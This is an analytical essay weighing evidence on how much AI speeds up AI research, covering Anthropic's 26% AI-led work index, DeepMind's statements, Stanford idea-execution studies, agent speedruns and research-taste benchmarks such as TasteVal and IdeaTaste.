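In April 2026 Anthropic said its gains were "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Five months later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of the share of the company's research and development that AI carries out. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

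The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic arrived at the figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and leadership to full autonomy. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

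The index is more informative than lines of code because it covers all of research and development, but Claude judged its own contribution, and two copies of the same model may share errors. A threshold can also make steady improvement look sudden. If Claude was almost able to lead a quarter of the tasks in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all past the threshold by August. The list of tasks comes from July, so it includes work that people took on only because AI had made it easy.

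The share of tasks that Claude leads is also a poor measure of speed. If the 26% it leads now took people no time and nothing else had changed, then by Amdahl's law researchers would be only 1.35 times as productive. To reach an uplift of 2.6, they would also have to do the other 74% about twice as fast. That is believable if Claude collaborates on most of it, and more of the gain would then come from work that people still lead than from work that Claude leads.

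The 26% is consistent with the April statement, because Claude can lead a task without having chosen it, designing and carrying out an investigation that a researcher has decided is worth doing. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of coding sessions with the most open-ended tasks, an increase of 50 percentage points in six months. For example, when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else. In about two hours, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. Claude had to judge what to test next, but people already knew that the crashes had to stop.

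Anthropic has also tested judgement more directly. It chose 129 points in real research sessions where the researcher had gone in an unproductive direction, showed Claude the work up to then and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, made the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

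Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had made a poor choice, so these percentages do not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. The improvement between models is more meaningful, since every model faced the same moments. It suggests that AI was already taking over some small decisions in April, when Anthropic said that its gains came mainly from execution. The test does not cover larger decisions, such as which problem a team should work on next quarter. Claude is reducing the human share of invention, starting with small decisions. Kwa's calculation does not account for this. If AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift at σ = 1 would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

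### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind has described a similar change in who writes its code but a different effect on research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company said in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of model capabilities had kept rising steadily. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

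The remaining 12% cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%, because Google DeepMind counted code changes and Anthropic counted kinds of research work. Under Anthropic's definition, Claude can also lead a task while people supervise it, and some of that steering might place the same work in Google DeepMind's 88%.

AI may have helped even if progress stayed steady, because progress might otherwise have slowed as ideas got harder to find. Google DeepMind compared its progress with its past, while Anthropic's employees compared their output with what they could have done without AI. The two companies could therefore report very different speed-ups even if their researcher uplift were the same. The October report is still good evidence against a large effect, because an uplift of 6 or 7 would be hard to miss in an index of capabilities.

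By late November the company's emphasis had changed, and its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in its recent gains and faster releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, clearly faster than before. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process ran without people, and he insisted that people would continue to oversee it.

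The company may have seen new evidence in those weeks, but both accounts could also be true. The October report was about how fast capabilities were rising, while Kavukcuoglu was partly talking about how fast the company released models. Making four versions of one model family, each with a different balance of speed and depth, takes a lot of training, testing and debugging but not necessarily four new ideas. An AI that only implements could therefore speed up releases a lot but have much less effect on the rate of invention and the long-run trend in capabilities.

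## AI-generated ideas that people had to carry out

Two Stanford University studies come closest to testing the case where AI invents and people implement. In the first, experts rated research ideas proposed by people and by an AI system. In the second, researchers carried out some of those ideas without knowing where they came from, and experts rated the results.

### Ratings before and after execution

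In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI concerned with text, to each write up one new way of prompting a language model. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, received the same instructions. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, discarded duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide who had written them, and 79 researchers rated them from 1 to 10.

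The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas for novelty (5.64 against 4.84) and about the same for feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. The human ideas were probably not the writers' best, since most writers came up with theirs on the spot and, on average, they ranked them only in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The raters also gave little weight to whether anyone could carry out an idea, as their overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility.

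In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then paid 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher named preferred topics, received a randomly chosen idea on one of them, and had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could change details such as the data set, but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Fifty-eight experts, who did not know which ideas came from AI, rated the papers and code. The table compares these ratings with those the same ideas had received as proposals.

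| Rating (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more after execution than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings, so reviewers had clearly overrated the AI's proposals. The AI's ideas also ended up with lower scores on every rating, but with only 43 projects those differences could be due to chance, so the study is weaker evidence that the AI's ideas were worse.

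Changes made during implementation explain little of the drop. Projects of both kinds needed about three changes each, all to experimental details. In six projects, all based on AI ideas, the researchers replaced a proposed evaluation by human judges with an automatic one to save time and money, but excluding these six did not alter the conclusions. A more likely cause is that people who rate a proposal tend to assume the method will work. One reviewer thought an AI proposal would make a paper worthy of any conference if the experiments succeeded. Once reviewers had results, they could see that a method barely beat a simple prompt, used a lot of computing power or lacked a comparison with earlier work.

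The proposals were also hard to judge in advance. In most cases, ratings before execution correlated only weakly with ratings afterwards. The correlation was moderately negative for the excitement ratings of AI ideas, so a laboratory that built the AI proposals rated most exciting would probably have done worse than one that chose at random.

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the AI generated on each topic were distinct, and the share of new ones fell as it generated more. Even so, carrying out all 1,400 distinct ideas across the topics at 103 hours each would take one person about 72 years of full-time work.

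The human writers spent an average of 5.5 hours on each idea, or about 5% of the time needed to write it up and carry it out. If invention's share, s, were 0.05, an AI supplying unlimited invention could raise research effort only to 1.05 times its old level at σ = 0, and to 1.11 times at σ = 0.5. The true share is larger, because interpreting the results also counts as invention. Still, judging by these hours, even very good ideas would have saved these researchers little time.

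The two studies cover only a 2024 model and prompting research, which needs little engineering or computing power. Two follow-ups from 2026 use ideas from newer models or a wider range of fields, but evaluate them without carrying them out. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) examines whether AI's ideas as a whole resemble those in published papers. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated AI ideas derived from their own papers.

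Some of the problems from 2024 had become smaller. Evans found that ordinary language models kept producing similar ideas, while reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, covered a wider range. Judgement had improved less, and automated judges, including the best available models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. However, the Stanford researchers had found that expert ratings of proposals were a poor guide to how the projects turned out, which limits how much such a model can help in sorting a long list of ideas.

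### What a survey can show about a queue

In a strict version of the reverse case, where AI invents and people implement, untested ideas should pile up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, found some signs of this in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% also said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

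More scientists in the survey reported a growing backlog than a shrinking one. But the survey didn't count hypotheses, so it can't show how long the backlogs are or how fast they are growing. Scientists also had more ideas than they could test long before AI, and few of them can say what their backlog would look like without it. Hall points out that the respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

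A backlog can also grow while research gets much faster. Suppose a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test all of them. If AI raises this to thirty ideas and twenty tests a month, the backlog grows by ten ideas a month, even though the laboratory tests twice as many ideas as before. In the strict reverse case, the number of tests would hardly rise. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to record when each hypothesis joined the list and when a researcher tested it or gave up on it.

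The importance of a backlog depends on the quality of its hypotheses as well as their number. The survey did not measure that quality, although many of the hypotheses seemed worth considering, its co-leader Mihai Codreanu said in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). About half of the respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so part of the backlog may consist of obvious next steps that a laboratory could leave untested without losing much.

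Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked AI what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. AI was therefore doing some of the inventing, but these scientists still did much of it themselves. Over half of the average scientist's messages were for reading and writing, rather than for inventing or running experiments.

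People are most likely to have to carry out an AI's ideas in fields where tests are physical. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that machines can run only limited kinds of experiments so far, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Codreanu told Gamble that researchers in computational fields can test ideas without leaving the computer, though they still need enough computing power and good data. AI research is one of those fields, so a backlog of untested ideas in a biology laboratory is weak evidence of a similar backlog at an AI company.

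### An algorithm that saves under 2%

By October 2026 AI could invent methods that experts had missed for decades. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes new algorithms that Claude discovered for two classic problems. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. The new algorithms reduce the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Earlier researchers had found only smaller savings, and they had built a large body of theory on the assumption that nobody could lower either exponent.

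Both problems reduce to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. Known methods either computed the whole result or worked out each wanted entry separately. The new algorithm builds on Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which splits the multiplication into smaller and smaller pieces, but it skips every piece that leads to no wanted entry. Most of the proof shows that few enough pieces remain.

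Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the result. For instance, Claude's proof gave only a randomised algorithm, and they produced one that needs no random choices. They left out some versions generated with Claude that had slightly better exponents, because these were much more complicated. Six weeks later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different algorithm for 3SUM and extended the approach to sums of any odd number of terms above three, where Alman and Vassilevska Williams had made no progress.

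The case doesn't fit either division of labour neatly, because people had to come up with new ideas to rework the algorithm as well as implement it. Claude did part of the checking by verifying the main results in the proof-checking language Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had also come close to the original invention, but the similar approaches they tried with other algebraic identities failed. Two publicly available Claude models found the key step in under half an hour when given notes on one such attempt and Coppersmith's paper. Without the notes, each model failed three times. In the successful runs, AI was completing an approach that people had supplied.

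The new algorithm for 3SUM is a major theoretical advance that saves almost no time in practice. For a list of a billion numbers, the old number of steps divided by the new one is:

(10⁹)² / (10⁹)^1.9992 = 10^(9 × 0.0008) = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017

This is a saving of about 1.6%. For shortest paths in a network of a million points, the saving is 0.7%. Halving the number of steps for 3SUM would require a list of 2^1250 numbers, or about 10^376, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

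These figures also leave out constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. If each step took 10% longer in the new algorithm than in the old one, the new algorithm would be slower for any list with fewer than about 10^52 numbers. The proof of their main bound on matrix products applies only to matrices whose number of rows has at least 640 digits, and treats everything smaller as part of the constant.

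An equivalent result about training language models would leave algorithmic efficiency, A, almost unchanged. More implementation work would not help, because even a program with no overhead could save only 1.6% on a billion numbers. Any practical gain has to come from further invention, such as a much lower exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams think the exponents can probably come down. The result is already valuable to the theory of algorithms because known connections between problems turn it into faster methods for dozens of others.

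Lean can check a proof against formal rules, so nobody has to spend 103 hours finding out whether it works. Most research ideas can't be checked this way. For example, an AI company can rarely do this for a new training method, because the method's value depends on how a model performs after training.

### Implementation that may stay with people

AI companies do not fit the case where AI invents and people implement well, because AI writes most of their code. If people's implementation work limits research there, the limit would have to come from the parts AI has not taken over, most likely reviewing AI's work, integrating it into larger systems and approving large training runs. *Google DeepMind's Conjecture Machines (2026)*, which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science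 funders.

The best evidence is about review, which is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed scientists and found that, of those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise.

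These figures give a rough estimate for a less extreme version of the reverse case, in which AI invents and implements but people check the implementation. With s = 0.2, if checking takes a quarter of the time that AI saves on implementation, the human-only share is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the ceiling at σ = 0 rises from 1.25 to 5. If checking takes a tenth, the ceiling is 12.5. Review would still limit research, but much less than writing code by hand does.

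The estimate assumes that engineers at AI companies check as much as scientists do. They may check less, because automated tests and other AI systems can catch many errors in code. Codreanu told Gamble that, at least in the short and medium term, people would still have to validate AI's work even if models became very good. But two of the reasons he gave, clinical testing and the replication of experiments, apply more to medicine and biology than to software.

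The evidence on integration is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's 88% figure for code changes that needed a person covers many kinds of work and does not measure how long the work took. The projects in the 2025 Stanford study needed only about three changes each to fit the available models and data, but each was a small, separate experiment. Adding a method to a company's main training system could be much harder, because the method has to work with every other method already there. AI is also taking over some of this work, such as dealing with crashing training jobs at Anthropic.

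Evidence about approving large training runs is mostly indirect. Approving a run is partly invention, since it means choosing which experiment to run, but it also determines when a finished method can be used. Small tests can miss benefits that appear only at large scale, so someone has to commit a lot of computing power on incomplete evidence. Faster coding does not make that decision easier.

Approval takes few working hours, so it barely affects a ceiling on speedup calculated from people's time, but it can cause long delays. Suppose AI shortens a 30-day project to one day, and the result then waits four days for a decision that takes a person an hour. The project takes five days, so it goes 6 times as fast instead of 30. A company could reduce the delay by letting AI approve smaller runs. It might keep the largest decisions with people even after AI became better at making them, because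 a mistake could waste months of computing power.

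## AI agents that search for improvements themselves

AI agents already do some of the inventing, though both thought experiments treat invention as a single task that belongs either to AI or to people. Given a training program and a score to improve, an agent can think of a change, write the code, run it and keep the change if the score rises, without a person choosing any of the steps. Agents mostly find the easier improvements, so people may keep doing some kinds of invention for much longer than others.

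### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple, while a robot picks faster but only up to a certain height. Let h be the share of improvements within an agent's reach. People and agents receive spending of x_H and x_A, and find undiscovered improvements at rates r_H and r_A. The share that nobody has found yet is:

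undiscovered = h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−h) e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. With unlimited agent labour, the first term falls to zero:

undiscovered → (1−h) e^(−r_H x_H)

If people have not yet worked on the problem, this equals 1−h, and no number of extra agents can lower it. If people have already made progress, unlimited agent labour removes a share h of whatever is left. People then find the rest at their old rate, so the agents have saved them a fixed amount of spending:

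ln(1/(1−h)) / r_H

Suppose people need a year to find half of the remaining improvements. Agents with h = 0.5 save them one year, agents with h = 0.9 save 3.3 years, and agents with h = 0.99 save 6.6 years. The gain comes quickly, and running the same agents again adds nothing.

This differs from the speed-up under a ceiling, where AI multiplies the output of every hour that people work. Cunningham and Shetty link their model to the law of motion for algorithmic efficiency (A) by making A^β proportional to ln(1/undiscovered). Unlimited agent labour therefore adds a constant to A^β once, while a permanent rise in research effort increases the amount people add to it each year. In the table, λ = β = 1, A starts at 1, and people alone add 1 a year.

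| Years | People alone | One-time gain worth three years of human work | Research effort doubled permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 11 | 14 | 21 |

The one-time gain helps more for the first three years, but after ten years it leaves A only 27% higher than it would be with people alone, compared with 91% for the permanent doubling. A laboratory could get both, because AI that implements people's ideas raises r_H and so helps people find the difficult improvements faster.

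The model also implies that a laboratory should use agents first and return to people before the agents run out of improvements. If agents find ten times as much per dollar as people do and h = 0.5, the laboratory should switch back to people once the agents have found 89% of the improvements they can reach. Getting equally far with people alone would have cost 2.7 times as much.

Each new generation of models raises h and brings another one-time gain. If releases come often enough, these gains will look like a lasting acceleration. This could explain why METR, as Mowshowitz notes, saw no strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic, even if each model soon reaches its limit.

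Two of the simplifications matter for the conclusion. The first is that human discoveries do not create new work for agents, although Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that in practice they do. For instance, a new training method comes with settings that an agent can tune. If every human discovery made a few more improvements available to agents, the agents would permanently multiply human progress, much as AI that implements people's ideas does.

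The model also assumes that people can find every improvement that agents can. The 3SUM algorithm that Claude discovered in 2026 is a counterexample in practice, since experts had missed it for decades. What is difficult clearly differs between people and AI, and some of the share 1−h may be easier for a future AI model than improvements that people would find first.

### What agents have found

Google's AlphaEvolve, announced in mid-2025, uses Gemini models to rewrite a program repeatedly, building on the versions that score best. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it made an important low-level routine in Gemini's training 23% faster and found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. The scheduling rule may be the more valuable result, because the routine is only part of training. If the routine took a tenth of training time, making it 23% faster would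 shorten training by less than 2%.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a project in which an AI agent spent about two days trying to improve the training of a small language model. Each test took about five minutes on one graphics processor. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training to GPT-2's level about 11% faster, or roughly half a per cent each. Karpathy had not found these improvements by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking. Many adjusted existing settings, and some only changed the random seed, which is unlikely to help any other model.

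The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight graphics processors as quickly as possible, gives a longer comparison. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. In October 2024 a human contributor's new optimiser, the procedure that updates a model's parameters during training, cut training time by 21%. Developers have since used this optimiser, called Muon, in much larger models, such as Kimi K2. Four later records are credited to AI systems alongside people. One saved about 1.2% by replacing slow loops with faster library calls, and another saved about 0.9% by combining two operations on the chip.

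The AI patches were about as large as a typical human contribution of the time. From early 2025 to April 2026, records saved about 1.3% on average, and none saved more than 8%. Muon's 21% is an unfair comparison for the agents' 1%, because Muon came earlier, when large improvements were still easy to find.

Easier ideas also produced most of the speedrun's progress. METR sorted the 77 records by how obvious their ideas were. The shallow and moderately difficult ideas together made training about 21 times as fast, which is 89% of the total 31-fold speedup on a logarithmic scale. An agent that could find all of these ideas would have produced most of the progress. However, many of them came from published research, so someone had to discover them first. The contest's times also do not measure Muon's value to larger models.

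These results are from mid-2025 to spring 2026, and models have improved a lot since. In July 2026 METR used the speedrun to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than people on any smaller budget and less on any larger one. METR started six models from a record set in March and let each spend up to $10,000 on model use and computing. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement.

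OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that persisted when METR repeated the measurements. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's, and considered most of what the agents tried to be minor tuning.

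At METR's rate, these gains equal two or three days of human work, less than the week to a month that Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated in the spring. One reason may be that the starting record already included an improvement found by AI, which left less for the next agent to find. The horizons are rough. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $14,400 if people needed $10,000 for each 1% gain, and $120 if they needed $1,000.

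*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models were improving quickly at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. Newer models also help people more. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that fine-tunes a language model, using either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, or 1.8 times as fast. This is a large difference between two models released in the same year. But the apple-picking model predicts that agents do best on small budgets, and eight hours is probably too short to show whether the gains level off.

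Cunningham and Shetty expected pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model, to be particularly hard for agents because it takes so long to learn whether a change works at scale. OpenAI's recent results make this less certain. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the prediction error of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Agents may have contributed, but larger training runs or more code in the training data could have had the same effect.

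### Designing experiments without writing code

The agents in these examples both invent and implement, so a better result may come from either. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model under test acts as a researcher, describing experiments in words and interpreting the results. A fixed coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it and reports back. Two other AI systems monitor the exchange to keep the researcher from coding and the coder from making research decisions.

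TasteVal has eight tasks, including choosing data for pre-training, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences. In an example that Jaffe and Sherburn published but did not use, the researcher has to select 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. Each attempt allows 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 processor. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limits, but without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

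The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Including computing, each attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0).

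This is strong evidence that AI can do at least one part of invention better than people. Reaching results in less than half the computing time is very valuable to a laboratory with limited compute for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that putting the three-month trend into the AI Futures Model would move its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, if the untested parts of research taste improved equally fast.

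The experiment also shows that separating invention from implementation need not worsen results much. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when the separate coding agent implemented its ideas and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Why final results improve more slowly

Jaffe and Sherburn's second measure compares a model's final score with the expert's, regardless of how much computing the model used. On a scale where a simple solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the leading models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

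The two measures can diverge because progress slows during an attempt. The first few experiments usually bring large gains, and later ones bring less, so a slightly better final score can be worth many hours of computing. As an illustration, suppose that each doubling of computing time adds 0.15 to the score, for models and experts alike. If final scores double every 14.6 months, the compute multiplier grows faster and faster:

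| Rise in final score over 14.6 months | Compute multiplier | Time for the multiplier to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.025 to 0.06 | 11 months |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.06 to 0.4 | 5.5 months |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 16 | 2.7 months |

Steadily improving results can therefore look like accelerating research efficiency. This probably explains only part of the gap, because the illustration speeds up gradually, while the real data have a fairly sharp break in December 2025. Uncertainty about individual models is also large, since a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks.

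The three-month doubling is therefore a poor estimate of how fast software progress is speeding up. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the time frees computing power for other experiments, but it may not find a much better method even if it uses the full 40 hours.

TasteVal also makes research easier than usual by providing clean scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and validation data in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, the drops were not statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantaged the models, because the experts in the baseline could see their scores.

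Models still handle uncertainty worse than good researchers do. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. However, models are getting better at predicting experimental results. The best models have closed about half the gap between simply guessing the previous score and the limit set by random variation. Better predictions reduce the need to run experiments, so they partly substitute for compute.

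### No new components

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web access sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published components, "modified" ones changed a component structurally, and "invented" ones contained a component not in the literature. None of the 540 counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts.

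Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so they included no inventions either. Evidently, neither people nor models needed a new component to do well within 40 hours of computing. TasteVal therefore provides little evidence about whether AI could invent something like Muon, the kind of discovery the apple-picking model places out of reach. It does show that combining known components well, which was most of what the experts did, no longer requires a person.

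### Choosing directions and questions

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own problems within a field, whereas TasteVal assigns the researcher a problem. They gave AI agents research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, including code generation and machine-learning systems, and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with papers that researchers published in 2026. A language model judged whether a proposal and a paper shared a problem, motivation, approach and research plan.

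The human papers also differed a lot from each other, so Zhong and colleagues used the overlap among them as the human level. The proposals reached about 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. Agents often picked the same problems as researchers, but seldom the same solutions. For example, one human paper reduced the overhead of moving experts in and out of memory in a mixture-of-experts model by retraining the gating network to reuse recent ones. One AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which experts it would need next.

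Generating more proposals did not help much. Zhong and colleagues increased the number from 300 to match the number of human papers, up to 17 times more, but the overlap plateaued far below the human level. This looks like the limit in the apple-picking model, where extra agents of the same kind search the same part of the tree. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* also found that AI ideas covered a much narrower range than human ones.

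Low overlap with human papers doesn't necessarily show bad taste, since ideas that nobody else had may be the most valuable. Zhong and colleagues tested this by asking eleven reviewers to rate proposals and papers without being told their source. On a scale of 0 to 100 for expected success, the reviewers gave AI proposals 50 and human papers 71. AI proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest, at 47. However, the reviewers recognised 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their scores. The human papers also had an advantage because researchers tend to publish ideas that worked.

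The overlap is a weak measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout had the most human-like ideas, but its proposals received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had some of the least human-like ideas, but its proposals beat the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, though not on feasibility or expected success. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive, and none was as capable as those at the top of TasteVal, so the 18% figure is little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

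In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested leading models in a different field, political science. For their benchmark, SnyderBench, they asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Graders, who were doctoral students and AI models, compared each proposal with a condensed paper by James Snyder, a leading researcher in the field, without knowing which was which. The graders judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which question would teach them more.

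GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time, while designs from nearly all the 2026 models won more often than they lost. Most models still lost on the choice of question. Some of the gain in design may be due to the age of Snyder's papers, many of which are decades old. But age does not explain why models did better on design than on the choice of question, because the graders compared the same papers on both.

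Hall and Myers offer two explanations. Models may lack a sense of what makes a question important. Or there may be no stable standard for them to meet, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. If the second explanation is right, a better model could not score much higher.

Evidence from AI safety research supports the first explanation, at least for that field. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of research proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. On the 92 pairs about which the researchers felt confident, one researcher would agree with another's preference an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers therefore shared a standard that the model largely missed, although excluding the uncertain pairs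 made human judgement look more consistent than it usually is.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a task close to its own work. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### What counts as invention

The benchmarks disagree about how good AI is at invention partly because each one measures a different piece of it:

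| Benchmark | What the model does | Standard of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Designs and interprets experiments on a given problem | Measured score per hour of computing | Best model ahead of experts |
| IdeaTaste | Proposes a problem and a method within a field | Overlap with later human papers, plus expert ratings | AI behind |
| SnyderBench, design | Plans a study for its own question | Graders' preference | 2026 models mostly ahead |
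| SnyderBench, question | Chooses a question | Graders' preference | AI mostly behind |
| TASTE | Judges between two proposals | Agreement with researchers | AI behind |

AI does best where experiments give quick feedback or a field has accepted rules for good design. It does worse when it has to decide what is worth doing and can learn the answer only from other people's opinions. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) also uses opinion as its standard, in this case the direction that a paper's authors recommend for future work. Their recommendations are a reasonable guide to what specialists think, but authors can be wrong about where their field should go.

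None of these benchmarks has a model choose a problem, then carries out the research and measures the value of the answer. IdeaTaste, SnyderBench and TASTE evaluate only proposals, and the Stanford studies found that ratings of proposals poorly predicted how the projects turned out. TasteVal runs the experiments, but on a single processor, where it cannot detect methods that help only at large scale. IdeaTaste would also score an idea far ahead of its time poorly, because no paper from the following year would match it.

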